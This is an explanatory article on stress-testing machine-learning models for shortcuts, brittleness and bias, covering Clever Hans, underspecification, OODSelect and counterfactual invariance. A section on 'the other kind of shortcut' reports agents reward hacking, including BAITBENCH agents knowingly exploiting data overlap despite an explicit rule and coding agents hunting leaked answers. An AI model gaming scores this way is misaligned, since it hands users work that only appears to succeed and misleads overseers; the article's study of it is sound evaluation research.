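# Stress-testing AI models for shortcuts, brittleness and bias before deployment, and the cost of finding failures late

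## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean to stress-test a model?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. To build one that recognises animals, developers collect labelled photographs and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then score it with a *held-out test*, which uses examples they set aside from the same source as the training data. With 10,000 photographs, they might train on 8,000 and test on the other 2,000.

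A high score on the held-out test shows that the model gives right answers on that kind of data, but not how it arrives at them. The model may have learned a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer, in which case it will fail wherever the pattern is missing. A *stress test* evaluates the model on inputs designed to check a stated requirement that the held-out test does not. For example, a bank that requires its loan model to ignore first names can swap the names on a batch of applications and count how many decisions change.

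The case for running such tests early rests on the claims that they catch these failures before deployment and that a failure costs more to fix if it is found later. Both claims are plausible, but either could be wrong. A stress test might miss the failure that matters or flag one that never comes up in use, and a late correction might cost little.

### Clever Hans

The best-known case of the problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to add, read, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes, giving most of his answers by tapping a hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission. A commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for tricks and reported in September 1904 that it had found none.

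Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, describes the experiments that explained the horse's answers. Pfungst mainly alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, so that the horse's fatigue or mood could not explain a difference. When Hans had to tap out numbers shown on cards, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials if the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right. When the men repeated each trial with the sum known to them, he got 29 of 31 right.

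Each of those repeated sums is close to what machine-learning researchers call a *counterfactual pair*, which is two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature. Here, that feature is whether the questioner knew the answer.

Blinders located the cue. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it certainly could not. Questioners, it turned out, bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. They did this without meaning to. (Later retellings often mention facial expressions; the signals that Pfungst identified were movements of the head.)

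A stress test meant to remove a cue has to remove it completely, as the blinder trials show. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials the observers could not decide whether the horse had peeked. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signal.

### Cows, camels and the ground under them

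"Clever Hans" has since become a common name for machine-learning models that get the right answer from the wrong evidence. A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, a photographer's signature might appear only on pictures of one kind of bird. A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious correlation, such as identifying the bird by the signature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally distinguishes the correlation in the data from the shortcut in the model, and equates Clever Hans behaviour with a shortcut.

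Steinmann and colleagues also trace spurious correlations to two origins. Some, like the signature, come from how the pictures were collected. Others exist in the world, where waterbirds really do spend more time on water than landbirds do. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. A water background is the wrong evidence for classifying a bird by its body, but it would be the right evidence for classifying habitats. Steinmann and colleagues allow that even a perfect correlation in the data can be spurious, so somebody has to specify which evidence the model should use.

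Suppose a held-out test contains 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, from the same source as the training photographs. The ground is grass in 95% of the cow photographs and sand in the other 25. It is sand in 95% of the camel photographs and grass in the other 25. A model might learn to go by the ground alone, labelling any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. Or it might learn to go by the animal. Suppose this second rule is right 92% of the time on either ground, because some animals are half hidden or far away.

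| Photographs | Rule that goes by the ground | Rule that goes by the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test (1,000) | 95% | 92% |
| The 50 exceptions within it | 0% | 92% |
| In use, with backgrounds evenly mixed | 50% | 92% |

The rule that ignores the animal scores three points higher on the held-out test, so a developer who picks the higher score will pick it. More generally, the ground rule's accuracy equals *p*, the share of photographs in which the animal stands on its usual ground, so it beats the animal rule only when *p* is above 0.92. The drop to 50% comes from a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. This would happen if farmers in a dry region used the model on photographs of their cows on sand.

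A high average can hide a subgroup on which the model does badly, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The invented test has four subgroups, one for each pairing of animal and ground. The ground rule scores 100% on cows on grass and 0% on cows on sand, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% while its average is 95%. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines the corresponding error as the largest expected error over all pairings of a right answer with a spurious feature. Standard training instead minimises the average error, which 50 exceptions in 1,000 photographs barely change.

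Real networks learn rules of this sort. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the shape. The researchers had designed the pictures to allow this shortcut, and they note that a convolutional network could not have taken it. But they cite the same pattern in ordinary photographs, including models that miss a cow on a beach and one that labelled an empty green hillside a herd of grazing sheep.

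Jiang and colleagues suggest testing a cow and camel classifier on camels on grass and cows on sand, which would show that it relies on the ground before anyone used it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such tests more generally. It treats each requirement on a model as a contract, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can prove false. For example, a contract might state that the classifier's answer depends on the animal, and a single cow labelled a camel because it is on sand would break it. A held-out test checks only one contract, about average performance on future data from the same source. Stress tests check others by comparing subgroups, shifting the data or editing single examples. They are more necessary because of underspecification, which means that one training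 procedure can return many models with equal held-out scores and different behaviour elsewhere.

### Brittleness and bias

The terms *brittleness* and *bias* often appear alongside "shortcut". A model is brittle if its output changes when the input changes in a way that should not matter, or if its performance collapses under mildly unfamiliar conditions. For example, a brittle translation program might garble a sentence because the user typed two spaces in a row. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people or how well it works for them, as when a speech recogniser makes errors twice as often for speakers with one accent as for everyone else.

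A shortcut can cause both brittleness and bias. A rule that identifies cows by the ground beneath them is brittle because its answer changes when sand replaces the grass. When a shortcut relies on a feature that stands in for a group of people, the result is bias. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool Amazon developed, which learned a preference for men from past human decisions. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. If changing only the college name changes an applicant's score, that single failure is an example of a shortcut, bias and brittleness.

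Much brittleness, though, has no known shortcut behind it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the wording and layout of standard test questions without changing the correct answers. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Typos are not cues to the right answer, but Romanou and colleagues raise the possibility that models have adapted to the formatting of well-known tests, and relying on a familiar layout would be a shortcut. The score drops alone don't show whether such a shortcut is responsible.

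Newer models show a similar unevenness on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 of them, in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 85.8% of families. Some of that gap is chance variation between repeated tries at the same question, which is unreliability but not brittleness in the strict sense. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models tested, which looks more like trouble making out the picture than reliance on a misleading feature. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figures come from the harder end of easy questions.

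Bias can also have causes other than shortcuts. A speech recogniser trained on few recordings of an accent may be bad at that accent without relying on any misleading feature. Geirhos and colleagues link "some—but not all" problems of unfair decision-making to shortcuts, and they define shortcuts broadly enough to include models that do well on the majority group but have high error rates for everyone else. Under the narrower definition, which requires the model to rely on a spurious feature, such a speech recogniser is biased but has not learned a shortcut. The distinction matters in practice because its developer will find no misleading feature to remove and needs more recordings of the accent instead.

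### The other kind of shortcut

"Shortcut" has a second meaning, which has become common with the spread of AI agents. These are models that work through a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. An agent takes a shortcut when it gets the score or reward without doing the work that the score was meant to measure. This is usually called reward hacking. In an early example, which Geirhos and colleagues class as shortcut learning, a program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

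A statistical shortcut is learned in training, and a photo classifier that relies on the grass leaves no record of doing so. An agent can also find a shortcut while working on a task, and its notes often describe what it is doing. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents small prediction problems whose data contained a shortcut they could take or ignore. In one problem, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could average a source's earlier values, which gave an excellent public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources. AI judges classed 57.1% of runs across all the problems as reward hacking. In the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time.

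The lookup was not clearly cheating in half the runs, where the instructions asked for the best score and did not forbid it, so an agent could fairly have treated it as part of the job. The other half included an explicit rule against exploiting such overlaps, which makes those runs better evidence of cheating. The rate was 54.0% with the rule, compared with 60.2% without it.

Both senses apply in this experiment, because the agent knowingly builds a model that relies on a spurious correlation. Gui (2026) blurs the distinction further in *Coding or Cheating?*, arguing that coding agents' search for leaked answers is itself a shortcut, learned in training environments where answers did leak. The two still need different tests. Changing the background of a photograph will expose a classifier that relies on the grass, whereas people usually find reward hacking by reading the agent's code and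 logs or by scoring its work on a test it could not see. It is clearest to use "shortcut" for the learned statistical rule and "reward hacking" for an agent's way of getting around its task.

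## Why do ordinary test scores miss these failures?

A held-out test comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same spurious correlations, and relying on them as a shortcut does not lower a model's score. Researchers have two explanations for why training produces models that use shortcuts. In the structural explanation, the shortcut improves the held-out score, so training favours it. In underspecification, models with and without the shortcut score equally well, and training produces an arbitrary one.

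The explanations predict different results when a developer trains the same model twice on the same data and changes only the random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the model's starting values. If the structural explanation is right, both copies should have the same defect. If the problem is underspecification, they may score the same on the held-out test but fail in different places.

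### When the shortcut raises the score

Telling cows from camels by the ground is one such shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar medical case, a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show. If so, the ink gives the model information it cannot get from the skin, and the most accurate model on those photographs has to use it. In a clinic, the model would be used as part of the diagnosis, when a doctor might not yet have marked the lesion. More photographs from the same doctors would not help, since they would have ink on them too.

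Models also learn shortcuts they do not need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks so easy that one would expect a model to succeed without using the spurious feature. They found that linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, still came to rely on it. The spurious correlation skews the training data, and gradient descent, the standard training method, responds to the skew.

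### When many models tie

D'Amour and colleagues proposed underspecification as a separate cause of failures in use. To define it, let *F* be the set of models that a training procedure could return. The risk of a model *f* is its expected error on examples from the training source *P*:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from *P*

Here X is an input, Y is the right answer and ℓ is a penalty for getting it wrong. The tied models are those whose risk lies within a small margin ε of the lowest risk any model in *F* achieves:

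*F*\* = {*f* in *F* : R(*f*) ≤ R_min + ε}

The procedure is underspecified if *F*\* contains many models. This does harm when those models behave differently on data from elsewhere, because a developer who looks only at held-out scores cannot tell them apart. *F*\* may well contain a model that does exactly what the developer wants. Choosing that model would lower the held-out score by almost nothing, whereas giving up the ink would lower it more.

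The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast. Their model divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the rate is close to (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In a city of a million people, the number infected at once peaks at about 300,000 with the first pair and about 45,000 with the second.

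D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values for the transmission rate and the infectious period, D, that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which forecast they got depended on the value of D they started the fitting from. They had generated the data from the same equations, so the failure was not caused by a wrong model. In practice, epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

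D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 polygenic risk scores with data from a mostly British group in the UK Biobank. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. Many variants are so closely correlated that researchers sort them into clusters and use one from each, and each of the 1,000 scores used a different selection. The scores did about equally well on held-out British data but varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The variants picked by a standard software tool did slightly better than random picks on the British data and no better on the other group.

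Some of that weakness is expected, because the order of 1,000 nearly equal scores is partly noise. But a developer choosing among models with such close scores has only that order to go by.

Models with tied scores can also reach the same answers in different ways. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained three models to answer questions about pictures and pushed them to use different features. The models gave identical answers to most questions while relying on different parts of the picture. They also proposed measuring underspecification as the fraction of all possible models, by volume, that fit the training and validation data but disagree with each other on shifted data.

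### Fifty copies of one image model

To see whether large networks behave this way, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times, changing only the random seed. On the held-out test of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies scored 75.9% ± 0.11. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on far more images; these copies differed only in the final stage of training. They then tested both groups on heavily corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which contains pictures of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

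| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out test. A copy one standard deviation above the average would get 22.1% of the pixelated images right and a copy one below it 17.3%, but you couldn't tell from their held-out scores which was which. The larger model had the same problem, most of all on images with altered contrast.

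The fifty copies lost 56 points on average when the images were pixelated, much more than they differed from one another, so even the best of them classified such images poorly. Underspecification explains the differences between copies but not the loss they share. That loss could have a structural cause, or it could be that pixelated images are harder to classify.

The medical results are less dramatic, and one of them is weak. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random start of the final training stage. Accuracy varied more between copies on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Chance is an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.007), although the new camera's test set had only 287 images. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar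 camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall. When D'Amour and colleagues compared four skin types with random groupings of the same images, only one stood out (*p* = 0.03). Four such checks would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

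Their language experiment is more relevant to shortcuts. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's accuracy barely predicted how much it relied on gender.

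### The evidence that better scores carry over

In many other results, however, the held-out score is a good guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data from its training source and on shifted data. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On many benchmarks, the points fell almost exactly on a rising line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on images from later years and on the region where they did worst, it accounted for 98.4%. Accuracy usually dropped on the shifted data, but the models ranked in the same order.

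Models with higher held-out accuracy often also do better on shifted data, and many researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. If the best models owed their scores to backgrounds and ink marks, they should do worst when those cues change. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied 172 pairs of datasets with over 31,000 networks and found no pair where higher held-out accuracy systematically went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together on only some of the pairs. On others, models with nearly the same held-out accuracy differed widely on shifted data, or all did badly on it, or the two accuracies were unrelated. Because they found no systematic trade-off, the researchers concluded that maximising held-out accuracy was still a good strategy.

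These findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from very weak to very strong, and across that range a model that does better on one test usually does better on the others. The fifty ResNet-50 copies would all sit at nearly the same point on the line, so the trend cannot be used to rank them. A developer can rely on the trend to choose between a 60% model and a 90% model, but not among models whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

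Miller and colleagues also analysed mathematically when to expect a line. They modelled two classes as round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift as a change in the clouds' size and position that includes a push in a random direction. In such a space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction a classifier uses to separate the clouds, so the push hardly affects the classifier. They proved that the probit accuracies then lie close to a line, and closer as the number of dimensions grows. The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the accuracies may no longer lie close to a line. A failing shortcut is more like the adversary's push than a random one, because the change affects the feature the model uses.

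Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test tumour detection, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that some models gained accuracy on the new hospital's images as they lost it on the held-out test, which Wenzel and colleagues had never seen. Teney's group found a similar trade-off on four of five other datasets.

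Teney and colleagues blame the earlier result on the choice of models. They had tested their own models after each of ten passes through the training data, and had trained some with a method that forces variety. When they kept only ordinary models after the tenth pass and plotted them together, the trade-off disappeared. Two other studies also found patterns other than a rising straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that accuracies on different subgroups form a moon-shaped curve when the data contain a spurious correlation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the line for coloured images of handwritten digits sloped upward when few training labels were wrong and downward when many were. The downward slope appeared only when models had fitted the wrong labels, and it disappeared when the researchers stopped training early.

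### How OODSelect looks behind the average

Models with higher test scores can also do better on a new dataset overall but worse on part of it. Suppose model A gets 70% on the held-out test and model B gets 90%. On 100 images from a new hospital, A gets 42 of the 70 ordinary cases and 24 of the 30 unusual ones right, while B gets 63 and 15 right. B does better overall, with 78 correct to A's 66, as its higher test score would suggest, but it does worse on the unusual cases.

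*Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun and colleagues, 2022) had already isolated a subset of this kind, called CIFAR-10-Neg, in one image dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets without anyone having to say what the examples have in common. It works as follows:

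1. Train a large number of varied models on the same data and record each one's held-out accuracy.
2. Run every model on every shifted example. Enter the results in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each example, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Fix the size S of the subset and give each example *j* a weight *s_j* between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the subset is then the weighted average of its row.
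4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make this quantity as small as possible: corr(held-out accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σ*s_j*)². The first term is the correlation across models, after the probit rescaling. The second is a penalty that keeps the subset near the intended size.
5. Check the result on other models. The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% serve to choose the best version of the subset, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

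Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray shows anything abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Accuracy on these had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on held-out X-rays from the first four collections. On a subset of 55,000 (77% of the total), the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the held-out X-rays tended to do worse on the subset. The paper's appendix gives a weaker −0.46 for a subset of that size, but −0.83 for 50,000 X-rays and −0.99 for 30,000.

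The subset could be cherry-picked, since tens of thousands of examples can form a vast number of subsets, and a search for a negative correlation will tend to find one. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones and with the examples that models most often got wrong. The table shows the largest subset they reported for each benchmark, with the correlations from their appendix. The last column uses ranks, so a few extreme models cannot distort it.

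| Benchmark | Subset (share of shifted data) | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified | OODSelect, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
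| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The random subsets show that taking fewer examples does not by itself reverse the trend, but they do not answer the objection because they did not come from a search. The most-misclassified examples address a different concern, that OODSelect merely collects hard or wrongly labelled examples. This control is convincing for the X-rays and the online comments, where equally large sets of hard examples show a strong positive correlation. It is less convincing elsewhere. Hard examples alone gave a correlation of −0.23 on VLCS, close to the −0.33 that OODSelect found, and the 7,500 hardest X-rays gave −0.44.

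The best evidence against cherry-picking is that the subset was checked on models that were not used to find it. A subset that fitted only the quirks of the models in the search should not reverse the order of other models. Salaudeen and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the X-rays, using different families of networks for the search and the check. The negative correlation weakened but remained. This shows that the subset captures something many models share, but because the search and the check used the same X-rays, it does not show that the same thing would happen with new patients.

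Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold for rank correlations, but on two of the benchmarks, PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive. This suggests that a minority of unusual models produced the negative correlation. PACS therefore offers little evidence of a hidden failure, and its subset was also tiny. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that such subsets may not exist in every dataset.

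It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. Of the chosen X-rays, 39% showed no abnormality, compared with 38% overall, so the search did not just pick out healthy or sick patients. A group of less common conditions of the lining around the lungs was somewhat more frequent, at 68% compared with 61%. The researchers also had AI models describe what set the chosen pictures apart, but judged this approach unreliable. For PACS, whose shifted images are all sketches, the answers included "extreme weather conditions". A spurious correlation is a plausible cause, but nobody has identified the feature involved. Given the digit experiments, errors in the training labels are another possible cause, and none of the controls varied those labels.

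A negative correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is at stake. It can be equally strong whether the worst models beat the best on the subset by one point or by forty. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but the correlations don't show it, because they describe a trend across hundreds of models and not the rank of the top one.

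Even with these limits, the X-ray and comment results weaken the case that a rising line means there are no harmful shortcuts. In an earlier paper with Sanmi Koyejo, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen argued that benchmarks with such a line are the wrong place to look for harmful shortcuts, because relying on every correlation in the training data does no harm there. OODSelect suggests that it does do harm on some of these benchmarks, but that the average hides it. A hospital that cares only about average accuracy can still choose the model with the best held-out score, but if it also cares about particular groups of patients, it has to test the model on those groups separately.

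It is unclear whether this carries over to general-purpose models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, without training them on the benchmarks. On the selected subsets, the correlations were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models or, since many of the datasets are public, equally familiar.

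## How is a stress test built?

Scoring a model separately on different groups of patients is one kind of stress test. Every kind requires the tester to make the same five decisions. For the cow and camel classifier, they might look like this:

1. State a requirement that a result could prove false. "The model should be robust" is too vague to fail. "The label depends on the animal and not on the ground" can fail.
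2. Choose the feature to vary, which here is the ground.
3. Produce the inputs, for example by photographing cows on beaches or pasting cut-out cows onto pictures of sand.
4. Choose the measure, such as the share of photographs whose label changes when the ground does.
5. Set the pass mark before running the test, say at most 2% of labels changed.

The last step is easy to skip, but it matters because a developer who has already seen that 6% of the labels changed can usually find a reason to accept that result.

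### Three kinds of comparison

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations. In the formulas below, *f*(x) is the model's label for photograph x, y is the right label, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not.

A *stratified evaluation* splits a test set by some feature A and scores each part separately. If *n_a* photographs have the value A = *a*, the accuracy on them is

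Acc(*a*) = (1/*n_a*) Σ 1[*f*(x_i) = y_i], summed over the photographs with A_i = *a*

The lowest of these scores is the worst-group accuracy. It depends heavily on which feature the tester uses to define the groups. In the invented test of 1,000 photographs, the rule based on the ground is right on 95% of each group, whether the tester splits the photographs by ground (grass or sand) or by animal (cow or camel). The failure appears only when the tester splits them by both at once.

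A *shifted evaluation* measures average accuracy on data from a different source, P′:

Acc(P′) = E[1[*f*(X) = Y]], with (X, Y) drawn from P′

The tester can collect new data or alter existing data, for instance by adding noise. If P′ mixes the backgrounds evenly, the ground rule becomes no more accurate than guessing. A drop in accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause, since the new photographs might also be blurrier.

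A *contrastive evaluation* compares the model's outputs on matched inputs, such as counterfactual pairs. If T is an edit that swaps grass for sand and sand for grass, the measure could be

Flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(x_i) ≠ *f*(T(x_i))]

The ground rule changes its label every time, while the animal rule gives both versions of a photograph the same label, even when that label is wrong. This test works on unlabelled photographs, but a useless model can pass it by giving every photograph the same label.

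| Rule | Held-out accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy with mixed backgrounds | Labels that change with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the ground | 95% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Goes by the animal | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

### Counterfactual invariance

The requirement behind the contrastive test has a formal definition. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

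*f*(X(z)) = *f*(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases that have zero probability. A tester who can make the pairs can check this directly, at least for those pairs. Often that is hard. It is difficult to turn a glowing product review into a scathing one and leave everything else about it unchanged. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant model must look like in ordinary data, where each example comes with only one value of Z. The answer depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

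In the cow and camel photographs, the label causes the features, because the animal in front of the camera determines the pixels. An invariant model then satisfies *f*(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which means that among photographs with the same true label, its predictions have the same distribution on grass and on sand. The tester should therefore compare cows on grass with cows on sand. Comparing all the grass photographs with all the sand photographs would be a mistake, because even a perfect classifier labels 95% of the first group and 5% of the second as cows, matching the share of cows in each.

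Now suppose a model predicts from a review's text how many readers will vote it helpful, and it must ignore whether the review is positive. Here the features cause the label, since people read the text and then vote. Suppose also that book reviews are more positive than others and that book buyers vote more readily. An invariant model then satisfies *f*(X) ⊥ Z, so its predictions should have the same distribution for all positive reviews as for all negative ones.

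Holding the label fixed would be misleading in this case. Among reviews with many votes, some positive ones owe their votes to generous book buyers. The negative ones got fewer votes that way, so they tend to be better written. A model that judged only the quality of the writing would rate them higher, and the test would wrongly flag it. If the link instead comes from how the reviews were selected, and is purely spurious, the tester should hold the label fixed.

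These checks can prove that a model is not invariant, but a model can pass them without being invariant. If moving cows from grass to sand made a model miss ten it had recognised and recognise ten it had missed, the number of cows it recognised would stay the same even though twenty labels had changed.

Veitch and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, a model predicted the ratings of clothing reviews, and the researchers altered the spelling of "the" and "a" so that it was linked to the rating. Ratings shape what people write, so the first condition is the right one. With a penalty for violating it, switching the spelling changed 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best with the other penalty. On real reviews, a penalty for violating the wrong condition made a model that predicted the product category more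 sensitive to swapped adjectives.

Invariance also discards useful information when the feature is relevant to the prediction. For example, enthusiastic customers might write longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful reviews, but a model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use that link to predict helpfulness. The tester still has to judge whether requiring invariance is sensible.

### Templates and edits that keep the answer

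The easiest way to produce text inputs is to fill in a template. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* as a method and software tool for listing the abilities a task needs and writing tests for each. To test whether a sentiment classifier handles negation, a tester can write "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of them negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of such negation tests in late 2019.

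CheckList also has two kinds of test that edit existing text. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline. Google's service failed 20.8% of these tests. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a rise of more than 0.1 as a failure, and the service failed 34.6% of these tests.

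A poor choice of measure can make failures hard to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models trained on film reviews labelled only positive or negative. They counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. The models failed 98.4% and 95.4% of tests with negated neutral sentences, such as "This aircraft is not private," but they also failed 94.6% and 81.8% of tests with neutral sentences that contained no negation. They may have failed the negated sentences because they never learned to give neutral answers, rather than because they misread negation.

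Software engineers call the edit-and-compare approach *metamorphic testing*. They developed it for the oracle problem, where nobody can supply the right output for every input. The tester instead states a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs on two related inputs should compare. The method is reliable only to the extent that the edit doesn't change the right answer, which the tester has to assume.

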